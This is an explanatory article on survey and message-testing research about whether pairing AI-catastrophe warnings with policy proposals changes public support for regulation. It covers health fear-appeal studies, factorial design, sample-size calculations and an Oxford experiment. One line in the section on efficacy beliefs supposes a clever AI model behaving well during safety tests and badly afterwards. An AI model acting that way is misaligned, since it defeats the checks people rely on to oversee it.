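# Experiments that pair warnings about AI catastrophe with policy solutions

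## The question and the terms it needs

Warnings about AI catastrophe are public messages in which researchers, campaigners, journalists or company leaders argue that advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, up to the death of most people or a permanent loss of human control. Some also include a policy proposal for reducing the danger. Psychologists have studied frightening messages, with and without a proposed remedy, since the 1950s, but mostly about health. There is little evidence on AI, and the closest test is an Oxford experiment that used fearful, hopeful and mixed articles.

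The difference between the two kinds of warning can be as small as one sentence. Here is an invented warning of the first kind:

Several companies are racing to build AI systems that outperform people at almost every task. Many researchers fear that nobody will be able to control such systems, which could lead to a catastrophe that kills billions.

And here is the second kind:

> Several companies are racing to build AI systems that outperform people at almost every task. Many researchers fear that nobody will be able to control these systems, and that they could cause a catastrophe that kills billions. Congress could pass a law that requires companies to test every powerful system for dangerous abilities and bars them from releasing any that fail.

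Both are *threat messages*, meaning texts, videos or headlines that warn of serious harm from AI. The testing law is a *solution*, a policy that the message presents as a way to reduce the threat. The first text is a *threat-only message* and the second is a *threat-plus-solution message*. To compare them, a researcher would randomly assign each participant to read one or the other and then ask everyone the same questions. Each group that reads the same text is an *arm* of the experiment.

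Adding a policy solution to a warning could raise support for regulation by giving readers something definite to favour. It could also have little effect, since polls already find majorities in favour of regulating AI, and a message cannot raise support much when almost everyone already agrees. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*. The added solution could also make readers less prone to *fatalism*, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome.

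The sentence could also alter *perceived threat*, which is how likely and how severe a person thinks the harm is. It might make the danger look smaller in two different ways. In a *reassurance effect*, perceived threat falls because the solution makes the problem look handled. In *solution aversion*, a person doubts that the problem is real because he dislikes the solution that comes with it. A reassured reader has too much faith in the testing law, while an averse reader may doubt the risk of catastrophe because he thinks any such law is government overreach.

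### Four policies that a warning might end with

Under *licensing*, a developer would need a government permit to train or release a model above some level of capability, much as a company needs one to run a nuclear reactor. The regulator could attach conditions to the permit, such as security standards, and withdraw it if the developer broke them.

*Pre-release safety testing* would require developers to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, before the public can use it. Proposals differ on who runs the tests and on whether a bad result blocks the release or only has to be reported. The invented warning uses the strict version, in which a bad result blocks the release.

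*Compute limits* would apply earlier, during training. Compute is the processing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, and a limit would forbid any training run above a set total. To enforce it, a government would have to know who owns large clusters of AI chips and what they run on them.

An *international treaty* would bind states. Each signatory would promise to hold the developers on its territory to a common rule, such as a compute limit, and would let the others check that it keeps the promise. Each signatory would usually still need domestic law to make its companies comply.

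A single legislature can enact the first three for the companies in its jurisdiction. A treaty needs the consent of rival governments, so a reader can approve of it and still expect it to fail.

### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

*Response efficacy* is the belief that a proposed solution would work if adopted. For example, someone has high response efficacy for a law requiring AI models to be tested before release if they think the tests would catch a dangerous model. They have low response efficacy if they expect a clever model to behave well during the tests and badly afterwards.

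*Political efficacy* is the belief that citizens can get a policy adopted and that government will respond. A voter who thinks Congress would regulate AI if enough constituents called has this belief, while one who thinks industry lobbyists would block any serious bill lacks it.

Fatalism about AI is the belief that someone, somewhere, will build an uncontrollable system regardless of what laws exist or who campaigns for them. It is broader than doubt about a particular law or legislature.

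A person may think a treaty would work but that governments will never sign it, which is high response efficacy with low political efficacy. She isn't necessarily a fatalist, because she may expect engineers to solve the problem without any law. The last sentence of the invented warning bears almost entirely on response efficacy, since it tells readers what the law would do but not how it could get through Congress. If the only survey question is "can anything be done about this?", the answers will mix response efficacy, political efficacy and fatalism, and a change in them will be hard to interpret.

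### Tetanus shots and the need for a remedy

The idea that a frightening message needs to offer a remedy comes from health research. In an influential early experiment, *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (Leventhal, Singer and Jones, 1965) varied how frightening messages about tetanus were and whether they gave a general recommendation to get inoculated or a specific plan for doing it.

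Fear produced more favourable attitudes to inoculation and stronger intentions to get a shot, but the level of fear made no difference to how many people actually got one. The specific plan significantly increased that number, though people needed some degree of alarm before a plan led to action.

Two points from this result may also apply to AI warnings, though the result doesn't show that they do. First, opinion and action responded to different parts of the message, so adding a solution might change how many people write to a legislator without changing stated support for regulation, or the reverse. Second, the plan covered how to get the shot, not how well the vaccine works. Its nearest counterpart in an AI warning would be a senator's telephone number and a suggestion of when to call, which is a different kind of addition from the testing law in the invented warning.

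Later research has done little to settle how fear affects behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without, which agrees with the 1965 result.

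Most researchers in this area now cite the extended parallel process model, which Witte (1992) built from the earlier work of Leventhal and others and set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. In Witte's account, perceived threat determines how intensely people respond, and efficacy determines the kind of response. Efficacy consists of self-efficacy, which is the belief that one can carry out the recommended act, and response efficacy. When threat and efficacy are both high, people deal with the hazard ("danger control"). When threat is high but efficacy is low, they deal with their own distress ("fear control"). According to the summary in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, danger control includes looking for information and forming an intention to vaccinate, while fear control includes avoiding the subject, rejecting the message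 and playing down the risk.

If frightened readers without a remedy defend themselves by minimising the danger, adding a solution to an AI warning should raise perceived threat, because readers no longer need that defence. A solution could also reassure readers, which would lower perceived threat. Both effects could occur in different readers, and the average would then show little change.

### What adding efficacy statements does in health research

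The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that statistically pools earlier experiments from 127 articles, with 248 independent samples and 27,372 participants. In every experiment, one group received a fear appeal and a comparison group received a milder message, a neutral one or none. For each sample, the researchers averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one number, *d*, the gap between the groups in standard deviations. A positive *d* means people moved in the direction the message advocated.

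Across all samples, *d* was 0.29 (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Tannenbaum and colleagues then divided the samples by whether the fear appeal included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works, that they can do it, or both.

| Fear appeal | Samples | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
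| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means the average person in the fear-appeal group scores higher than about 67 percent of the comparison group. For a *d* of 0.21, the figure is about 58 percent, and for no effect it is 50 percent.

The figures favour the weak version of the theory, in which a fear appeal without an efficacy statement works less well, over the strong version, in which it backfires. On average, messages that frightened people without offering a remedy still moved them in the intended direction, but only about half as far as messages that included one. Other reviewers have been less optimistic about threat-only messages, and Tannenbaum and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) that reported negative effects.

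The gap between 0.21 and 0.43 does not measure the gain from adding a solution to a warning, for two reasons. First, the 92 samples and the 154 come largely from different experiments, on different topics and with different audiences, and Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that such comparisons are correlational. Second, *d* measures the effect of more fear against less. Where the comparison group received no message at all, the 0.43 includes any effect the efficacy statement had by itself.

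Better evidence comes from the experiments in the same data that tested a threat with both stronger and weaker efficacy messages. In most of them, the threat had a larger effect when paired with the stronger message. In Wong and Cappella (2009), for instance, which had over 270 people in each comparison, the threat's effect on intentions was -0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy. But Wurtele and Maddux (1987), who urged people to exercise, found their largest effect (1.42) with no efficacy message, in a comparison of only 40 people.

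Some low-efficacy messages also describe a response as less effective, rather than leaving its effectiveness out. In a study of breast self-examination by Roskos-Ewoldsen, Yu and Rhodes (2004), the low-efficacy message described self-exams as less effective at detecting cancer. An AI warning that describes only the danger makes no claim about how well any policy would work. Studies of that design may therefore overstate how much a threat-only message loses by leaving out a solution.

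In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison of high with moderate levels of fear, the extra fear made no detectable difference (*d* = -0.05, with a wide interval from -0.34 to 0.24). Based on this small set of samples, a writer who has already described a serious danger has little to gain from making it sound more frightening.

### Why the step from health to AI policy is uncertain

A tetanus shot protects a person whatever his neighbours do, but no one can enact a treaty alone. To act on a message about tetanus, a person has to believe that the disease is dangerous, that the shot prevents it and that he can get to a clinic.

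To act on a warning that ends with an AI treaty, a reader has to believe that the danger is real, that a treaty would reduce it, that his own government would sign, that rival governments would sign and comply, and that a letter from him would make some difference. Suppose he thinks the treaty has an 80 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe if governments adopt it, and a 5 percent chance of being adopted. He then has a 4 percent chance in mind that the treaty will prevent the catastrophe, and his letter barely changes that figure. Stronger claims about how well the treaty would work cannot raise that chance above 5 percent. In health messages, self-efficacy covers the last step, which is small for most recommended acts. In AI policy, political efficacy takes its place, and it depends on what other people do.

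We can learn little from the pooled experiments about how much this matters. Only 43 of the samples in the meta-analysis were about topics other than health. Their average effect was much the same (*d* of 0.31), which is mildly encouraging, but they include topics such as driving safety, where individuals can also protect themselves. Thirteen samples dealt with the environment or society, with a *d* of 0.24 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. The participants were also young, averaging about 23, and more than half of the samples consisted of university students. The pooled outcome combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether an efficacy statement made people less fatalistic or made the danger look smaller.

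The gap is probably narrower for opinions than for actions. A person can say in a survey that he favours a testing law in seconds, whatever he thinks of Congress. Low political efficacy should matter much more to someone deciding whether to spend an evening writing to a senator.

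## How to test whether adding a solution changes a warning's effect

To find out what a solution adds to an AI warning, a researcher can write the warning and the solution as separate passages and randomly assign people to read neither, one or both. Statisticians call this a *two-by-two factorial design*, because there are two ingredients, the threat and the solution, and each is either present or absent. They call the four arms *cells*. Here are the cells with invented figures for the share of people who support regulating AI:

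| | No solution | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | No message: 70% | Solution only: 73% |
| Threat | Threat only: 74% | Both: 79% |

Random assignment makes the four groups alike on average before they read anything. If the groups differ afterward by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

### Two quantities to calculate

The effect of the solution given the threat is:

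both − threat only = 79 − 74 = 5 points

A campaigner who has already decided to warn people, and is deciding whether to end with a proposal for a testing law, needs to compare the effect of the warning alone with the effect of the warning plus the proposal. This comparison uses only two of the four cells.

The *interaction* takes all four:

(both − threat only) − (solution only − no message) = (79 − 74) − (73 − 70) = 2 points

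The interaction measures whether the solution raises support more among people who have just read about the danger than among people who haven't. Witte's model of fear appeals implies that it should, because in that model the way frightened people respond depends on whether they are offered a remedy. If the solution raised support by five points both with and without the warning, the interaction would be zero. The campaigner should still mention the law, since the sentence about it would persuade people that testing laws are a good idea whether or not they were afraid, but the result would not support Witte's model.

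A ceiling effect can distort the interaction. If 96 percent of the threat-only group already support regulation, adding the solution can raise support by at most four points, even if it raises support by ten points among people who read no warning. The interaction would then be negative for reasons unrelated to fear. Asking about a policy that divides opinion reduces this problem.

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory behind this design to the statisticians Fisher and Yates, who developed it for agricultural research. Fisher argued that researchers can learn how two ingredients combine only by testing each one with and without the other. Yates defined the interaction as half the figure given above, so that it has the same precision as the average effect of each ingredient. In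 the invented table, his interaction would be 1 and the solution's average effect would be 4. Adding the two gives the solution's effect with the threat (5), and subtracting the interaction from the average gives its effect without the threat (3). Anyone comparing published interactions needs to know which definition the researchers used.

Some medical trials use the same four cells but assume that the interaction is zero. Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, which gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers assumed that neither drug changed the other's effect, so they could use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. A researcher who made the same assumption about the AI messages would report that the solution adds 4 points. That figure averages the solution's effect on people who read the warning with its effect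 on people who didn't, but the campaigner's readers will all have read the warning.

The solution-only text can easily contain a small threat message of its own. The testing law in the invented warning, for example, requires companies to check for "dangerous abilities". A cleaner version would say only that Congress could require companies to test powerful AI systems before releasing them, and the arm with both passages would have to use the same wording.

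### What else changes along with the solution

The invented warning has 37 words without the testing law and 61 with it. A longer text takes more time to read and may seem better researched, so the threat-only group should get filler of about the same length. This would do:

> Developers train these systems on text and images, using specialised chips in rows of metal racks inside large, windowless, cooled buildings.

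Filler should be on topic but mention neither a danger nor a policy. Researchers should also control anything else that might differ between versions by accident. For *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an experiment with short stories about AI, researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to keep length and tone constant.

A solution also tends to make a text more hopeful, and readers may respond to the hope rather than to the policy. To check for this, researchers can add an arm in which participants read the warning plus a hopeful sentence with no policy in it, such as "Many researchers believe there is still time to prevent this." If responses shift as much in that arm as in the testing-law arm, the law itself is adding little. A more thorough approach is to vary mood and policy independently, as in a climate experiment described in LSE Impact Blog's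 *Nano targeting or mass appeal* (2025). Participants repeatedly chose between two policy messages whose features varied, including an emotional opening that could be negative, positive or absent.

Adding a plan can also change how readers see the writer. They may think he is serious and informed, or that he is a lobbyist exaggerating a danger to promote a law. Giving every version the same byline does not solve this, but researchers can at least measure it by asking all groups how much they trust the writer and whether they think he has an agenda. Changing the byline may matter less than one would expect. In an experiment on messages about AI, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that it made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.

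The threat-only text ends with the death of billions, while the longer one ends with a law. The last sentence may affect people's mood when they answer the next question. To separate the effect of the solution from the effect of its position, the researcher can put the law before the danger for half of the people who read both. Ending every version with the same neutral sentence also helps.

The hardest problem is that participants can guess which answer the researcher wants. When people read about a testing law and are then asked whether they favour testing laws, some will say yes to be agreeable. A researcher can make the hoped-for answer less obvious by listing the law among policies that no text mentioned, or by asking the question a week later in what looks like an unrelated survey. She can also give people the chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator,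 since they are less likely to do that just to be polite.

The solution-only cell helps here too, because people in it get the same cue. If the cue inflates support by the same amount with and without a warning, it cancels out of the interaction. It still inflates the simpler difference between the warning-plus-solution and warning-only arms, so a researcher who runs just those two arms has to rely on the other remedies.

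Finally, results from a single text may not apply to solutions in general. A testing law, for example, might do well because the sentence is crisp or because the word "test" sounds sensible. Researchers can address this by writing several versions, such as three warnings and four policies (licensing, testing, compute limits and a treaty), and giving each person a random combination. With 1,250 people reading both a threat and a solution, about 310 would see each policy. That is enough to estimate the average effect across policies well, but too few to compare the policies precisely.

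### How many people the experiment needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment will detect a real effect. A sample-size guide from Wharton (2021) gives 80 percent as a frequent benchmark. The usual limit on the risk of a false alarm, which means reporting an effect that doesn't exist, is 5 percent. Researchers who follow both conventions therefore accept a 20 percent risk of missing a real effect, four times their risk of a false alarm.

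For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person supports regulation, the number of people needed in each of two arms is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares who say yes in the two arms. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual answers vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, which requires the observed gap to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate differs from the truth by chance. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80 percent of experiments to meet that requirement.

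To detect a rise in support from 70 to 75 percent, the calculation is:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,250 per arm

Estimating the interaction takes more people because it combines four uncertain numbers instead of two. The sum in square brackets roughly doubles, to about 0.8, which gives about 2,500 people per cell, or 10,000 in all. The table compares the sample sizes needed for three quantities, each with a true size of five points.

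| Quantity | People per cell | Total for four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the solution over both rows | 625 | 2,500 |
| Effect of the solution given the threat | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Interaction | 2,500 | 10,000 |

A researcher who only wants the effect given the threat can drop the other two cells and recruit 2,500 people instead of 5,000.

Even 10,000 is optimistic, because it assumes a five-point interaction, which would mean, for example, that the solution adds five points after a warning and nothing without one. More plausibly, the solution has some effect in both cases. The research-methods blog Data Colada calculates that if the effect shrinks by 70 percent instead of vanishing, the experiment needs four times as many people per cell as the original two-arm study, or about 5,000 per cell here. Detecting the two-point interaction in the invented table would require about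 15,000 per cell.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, uses similar reasoning. An interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect, and if it is also half as large, the researcher needs four times the precision and therefore sixteen times as many people.

Researchers sometimes avoid this expense by testing the solution's effect separately in each row and comparing whether each result is significant. Suppose the invented table came from an experiment with 1,250 people per cell. The five-point effect after a warning would be statistically significant (*p* = 0.003), while the three-point effect without one would not (*p* = 0.10). But the difference between the two effects is two points with a standard error of about 2.5, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42), so these results don't show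 that the solution only works on people who have read a warning. Data Colada lists this mistaken comparison among the likely reasons why so many small studies claim to have found interactions.

Many questions about AI use a rating scale instead of a yes or no. For these, the smallest difference that two arms of *n* people can detect with 80 percent power, in standard deviations, is:

*d* = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

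With 300 people per arm, the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is about 0.23 standard deviations. The Oxford experiment recruited 1,200 Americans, which would be 300 per arm in a design with four equal arms. Arms of that size can reliably detect a rise in yes-or-no support from 70 to about 80 percent, but they would detect a true rise of five points only about 28 percent of the time. A null result from arms of 300 is therefore weak evidence that a solution has no effect.

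Studies in this field often have fewer participants per condition. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal from the British research group Social Change Lab, describes plans for tests with about 1,600 participants and eight conditions. That is at most 200 participants per condition, enough to detect an effect of about *d* = 0.28.

Effects in comparable climate research tend to be small. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in which reading an article about climate protest raised support for environmental policies by 3 percent, from a baseline of 47 percent. If that means three percentage points, an experiment would need about 4,350 people per arm to detect it reliably. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) describes five replication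 studies, with 3,216 people in total, that found only limited evidence that three highly cited climate messages are persuasive. The follow-up covered ten messaging strategies and used 13,544 people. An AI study comparing several solutions should probably have a sample of similar size.

Each extra outcome tested adds another chance of a false positive, and guarding against this requires a still larger sample. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) gives an example from research on racial discrimination. A two-by-two experiment needed 720 people to detect both average effects and the interaction when each test had its own 5 percent threshold. It needed 1,056 when the chance of any false positive across the three tests was limited to 5 percent. An AI experiment that tests support, fatalism and perceived threat could divide its 5 percent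 among the three outcomes, which would raise the number of people needed per arm from 1,250 to about 1,660.

Researchers can recruit fewer people if participants rate their support on a scale both before and after reading, because this removes much of the variation between individuals. When the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls by about half. However, people who have just answered a question about AI regulation will find it easier to guess what the study is about.

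### Randomised experiments and dial tests

A randomised experiment with a control group is the only one of the three common methods that can measure how a solution affects beliefs. Researchers can ask each group about support, fatalism and perceived threat after it reads one text, and use the control group to measure what people think without the text. But the experiment only measures the effect of whatever the researchers vary. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* discusses a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The trial varied the harm that the message described, so its results can inform which danger to lead with, but not whether to add a policy.

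In a *dial test*, people watch or listen to a message while turning a handheld dial, or moving a slider on a screen, to show how much they like or agree with it. Software averages their readings and plots them as a line over the course of the message. The method is good at finding the phrase that makes ratings drop, which a questionnaire at the end would miss. A moderator often then asks the group why the line moved.

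A rise in dial ratings when the speaker turns from danger to policy is hard to interpret, though, because listeners may approve of the policy or may be relieved that the frightening part is over. Measuring what the policy added would also require a comparison group that hears the script without it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), for example, used a script that moved from present and future dangers to government policies, but it reports no comparison group that heard only the dangers.

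Reactions in the moment may also fade. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a real-time test of five messages about AI policy in Britain. Hopeful messages did well while people were listening, but their appeal fell sharply on reflection if they named no actor or plan. If that pattern is general, dial tests will overstate the appeal of vague solutions.

Group methods can still be useful alongside an experiment. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers ran a pilot and the first wave of a survey experiment, then took the frames that had tested well into facilitated group conversations. These conversations let them hear how people reasoned with a frame and refine its wording.

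### Best-worst choice and the October 2025 test

In *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff, respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and the agency Blue State ran the best-known MaxDiff test on AI risk on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 18 messages and 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four messages chosen at random.

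The simplest way to score such a test is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times displayed

In MaxDiff, a message that appears 100 times and is chosen as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times scores (40 − 15) / 100 = 0.25. If people chose at random, every message would score about zero. Respondents have to choose between messages, so they can't call all of them "very compelling", as they often do with ratings. This makes MaxDiff useful where a ceiling effect is likely, as it is for AI regulation.

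*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that jobs was the highest-scoring theme, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

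A single message can also change a theme's average a lot when the average is based on only three. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," pulled the mental health average down sharply. Without it, the theme averaged about zero. The existential risk score may also depend partly on the particular messages used.

All six themes are kinds of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues also compare persuasive tactics. The ones they discuss are stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or to what other people think, and telling an emotional story. The researchers report no comparison between messages with and without a policy. Some of the consensus appeals could have mentioned a popular policy, but then the effect of the policy could not be separated from the effect of the appeal.

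Suppose someone repeated the exercise with nine threat-only messages and the same nine with a testing law added, and the versions with the law scored higher. That would indicate that people found them more compelling. It would not show whether adding the law made people less fatalistic or changed how large they thought the danger was, because the exercise measures neither.

Adding those questions at the end would not fix the design, because no group would have read only warnings without a solution. With 15 random sets of four, a typical respondent in the October test saw 17 or 18 of the 18 messages, so her beliefs afterwards would reflect nearly all of them.

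The scores are also relative. In every question, people pick one message as most compelling and one as least compelling, so the scores balance out to about zero across the whole set. If all 18 messages made people keener on regulation, the scores could be the same as if all 18 put people off it. A low score for existential risk therefore shows only that people found the other messages more compelling, not that existential risk messages fail to raise support.

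People can also find a message compelling without acting on it politically. Jobs was the top-scoring theme, yet Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect the risk to their own job with politics, and often see retraining as their own responsibility. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for the psychological mechanisms they propose, and they call for controlled studies that show people different framings of AI risk and measure attitudes and behaviour.

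MaxDiff is better suited to an earlier stage. A researcher with 20 draft descriptions of a testing law could use it to pick the three or four that people find most compelling, then test those in the two-by-two experiment.

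## The Oxford experiment with fear, hope and mixed articles

Johanna Roniger ran the closest existing test of what a solution adds to an AI warning for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. In a survey experiment, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article described only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. Roniger was studying emotional appeals rather than policy proposals, so her results are hard to apply to warnings paired with policy solutions.

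She probably ran the survey in the summer of 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT and a few months after technology leaders called in an open letter for a pause on some AI research. Her public summary gives no fieldwork date, but she had one summer for the dissertation and modelled several of her questions on a poll that the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023.

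### What the participants read

All three articles explained that AI seems to be advancing rapidly and that powerful future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors use them to do harm (misuse) or because the systems get out of control (misalignment). The rest of the content differed between the articles.

| Group | What the article stressed | Nearest cell in a two-by-two design |
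|---|---|---|
| Control | No AI risk article | No message |
| Fear | Only the risks | Threat only |
| Mixed | The risks, then efforts to reduce them | Threat plus solution |
| Hope | Efforts to reduce the risks, in an optimistic tone | None |

Readers of the hope article learned both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that there were possible solutions. Because no group read about solutions alone, the experiment can't measure the interaction between the warning and the solutions.

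Roniger wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable. After reading, participants reported which emotions they had felt. This was partly a *manipulation check*, a test of whether the fear article frightened people and the hope article made them hopeful. They then answered questions about the risk, two policies and what they planned to do.

### The fear article raised perceived risk the most

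Participants rated the level of existential risk from AI, and of large-scale risk short of that, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They also estimated how likely each was within five and ten years. The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The differences between groups were statistically significant on every measure of existential risk.

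The fear article had a large effect at both ends of the scale. In the control group, 2 percent of people chose 7, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fear article. The share choosing 1 after the fear article was a third of that in the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, about 6 people in the control group and about 27 in the fear group chose 7. The 95 percent confidence interval for that seven-point difference is roughly 3 to 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

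In Roniger's analysis, fear explained most of the increase in perceived risk, but readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

These results count against the common worry that people will respond to extinction warnings by minimising, avoiding or rejecting them. Trippenbach and colleagues argue from terror management theory, a body of psychology, that people defend themselves against reminders of death in these ways. Roniger's participants did the opposite, at least in the minutes after reading. However, survey participants have agreed to read whatever the researcher gives them, whereas someone who sees the same article in a newspaper can skip it.

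### All three articles raised support for a federal agency

Roniger asked whether participants would support a federal agency regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Rethink Priorities had estimated that 70 percent of American adults thought AI should be regulated this way and 21 percent thought it should not. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had found 55 percent in favour in a poll with very similar wording.

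Support was significantly higher in all three article groups than in the control group. It was highest after the hope article, but the differences among these three groups were not significant.

The fear article contained only risks, and its readers still became more favourable to an agency. This is fairly good evidence that a warning without a solution can raise support for regulation. It agrees with the health research, where frightening messages usually moved people in the intended direction even without an efficacy statement.

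The experiment gives no good evidence that a solution raises support further. The hopeful article's lead over the fearful one could easily be due to chance, although an automated summary posted beneath Roniger's account presented it as a finding that hopeful appeals create more support. The results also don't show that the articles were equally effective, since groups of about 300 are too small to rule out a modest difference. A ceiling effect may also have reduced the differences between the three articles, though all of them still raised support above the control group's level.

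### The fear article did most for a pause

The other policy was a six-month pause on certain AI development. As in the Rethink Priorities poll, Roniger gave participants a short overview of opinions about a pause before asking whether they supported one. In that poll, 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it.

The fear article had the strongest effect in this experiment. Support for a pause was more likely among people who felt more fear and less likely among those who felt more hope. Older people and women were also more supportive, as in the poll.

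The poll gives some independent support for the contrast between the two policies. Its respondents had not read any article, but those who worried more about AI, or thought extinction more likely, were also more likely to favour a pause. The same beliefs were only weakly related to support for an FDA-style agency, and Rethink Priorities did not consider that relationship robust. People can want an agency for ordinary reasons, such as faulty products or scams, but they may need to be alarmed before they favour stopping development.

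If that is right, the effect of a hopeful passage depends on which policy the writer wants. Adding one may reduce support for a pause without reducing support for an agency. This evidence is only suggestive, because the articles being compared differed in several ways.

### Small effects on plans to read and talk about AI

Participants also said how likely they were to look for more information about AI risks and to start a conversation about them in the next six months. Both intentions were significantly stronger after reading either the fear or the hope article than in the control group, though the effects were small. Participants who felt more fear or more hope also tended to have stronger intentions.

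Roniger does not list the mixed article among those that beat the control group. The mixed article more likely had a similar small effect that narrowly missed significance than no effect, since it would be odd if fear and hope each encouraged people to learn more but cancelled out when combined.

These are only stated plans, and in the 1965 tetanus experiment fear strengthened intentions without producing more shots.

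### The claim about how well regulation would work

Roniger's most useful suggestion for campaigners is that telling people regulation would be effective may increase support for it even more than frightening them does. This suggestion comes from a *mediation analysis*, which tries to estimate how much of a message's effect comes through each of the beliefs and feelings it changes.

In its simplest form, the analysis fits two equations:

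*M* = *i*₁ + *aX* + *e*₁

*Y* = *i*₂ + *c′X* + *bM* + *e*₂

*X* is 1 for people who read the hope article and 0 for people in a comparison group. *M* is the possible mediator, such as response efficacy, which is how effective a person thinks AI regulation would be. *Y* is support for regulation. The *i* terms are constants, and the *e* terms are the variation each equation leaves unexplained.

The number *a* is how much the article changes the mediator, and *b* is how much support differs between two people who read the same article but are one point apart on the mediator. Multiplying them gives the *indirect effect*, the part of the article's effect that supposedly passes through the mediator, and *c′* is the rest of the article's effect.

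There can be several mediators at once, and they can pull in opposite directions. Roniger found that fear predicted more support for regulation, so the hope article should have been at a disadvantage. She attributes its slightly better result at least partly to two other beliefs, since its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. Invented numbers show how this could work when comparing the hope article with the fear article:

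| Mediator | Change due to the hope article (*a*) | Link to support (*b*) | Indirect effect (*a* × *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −1.0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Perceived effectiveness of regulation | +0.5 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Credibility of the article | +0.4 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | +0.10 |

In this example, the hope article loses 0.20 points of support because it frightens people less, but gains 0.30 through the other two beliefs. The overall difference is small even though the articles affect support in different ways. Something similar may have happened in Roniger's experiment. If so, a message that combined the fear of one article with the confidence in regulation of the other might raise support more than either did alone.

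The weak point is *b*. Roniger assigned the articles at random, so a difference between groups in perceived effectiveness can be attributed to the articles. But she did not randomly assign the belief that regulation works. People who hold it may differ from those who don't in many other ways, and those differences could explain why they support regulation more.

Trust in government is an obvious candidate. People who trust federal agencies will tend to think an AI agency would work and also to want one. Suppose persuading someone to rate regulation one point more effective would raise their support by only 0.1, and the other 0.3 in the table reflects trust. The true indirect effect is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a quarter of the estimate. Researchers can adjust for trust if they have measured it, but they can never be sure they have measured every such factor.

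Causation could also run in the opposite direction. Someone who already likes the idea of an agency may therefore say it would be effective, or may find an article credible because it agrees with them.

The experiment also did not establish that hope did better than fear, so the analysis may have no such difference to explain. The analysis is more useful as a hypothesis about how to write a message. To test it, a researcher could give everyone the same warning and proposed law, then randomly vary whether the text includes evidence that similar laws have worked, such as a sentence about unsafe drugs that the FDA kept off the market. If the evidence raised support, the case for stressing effectiveness would no longer depend on *b*.

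### How close the mixed article comes to adding a solution

In Roniger's experiment, comparing the mixed article with the fear article comes closest to showing the effect of adding a solution. Readers of the mixed article perceived less risk than readers of the fear article, but the two groups' support for a federal agency did not differ significantly. The mixed article also had a weaker effect on support for a pause.

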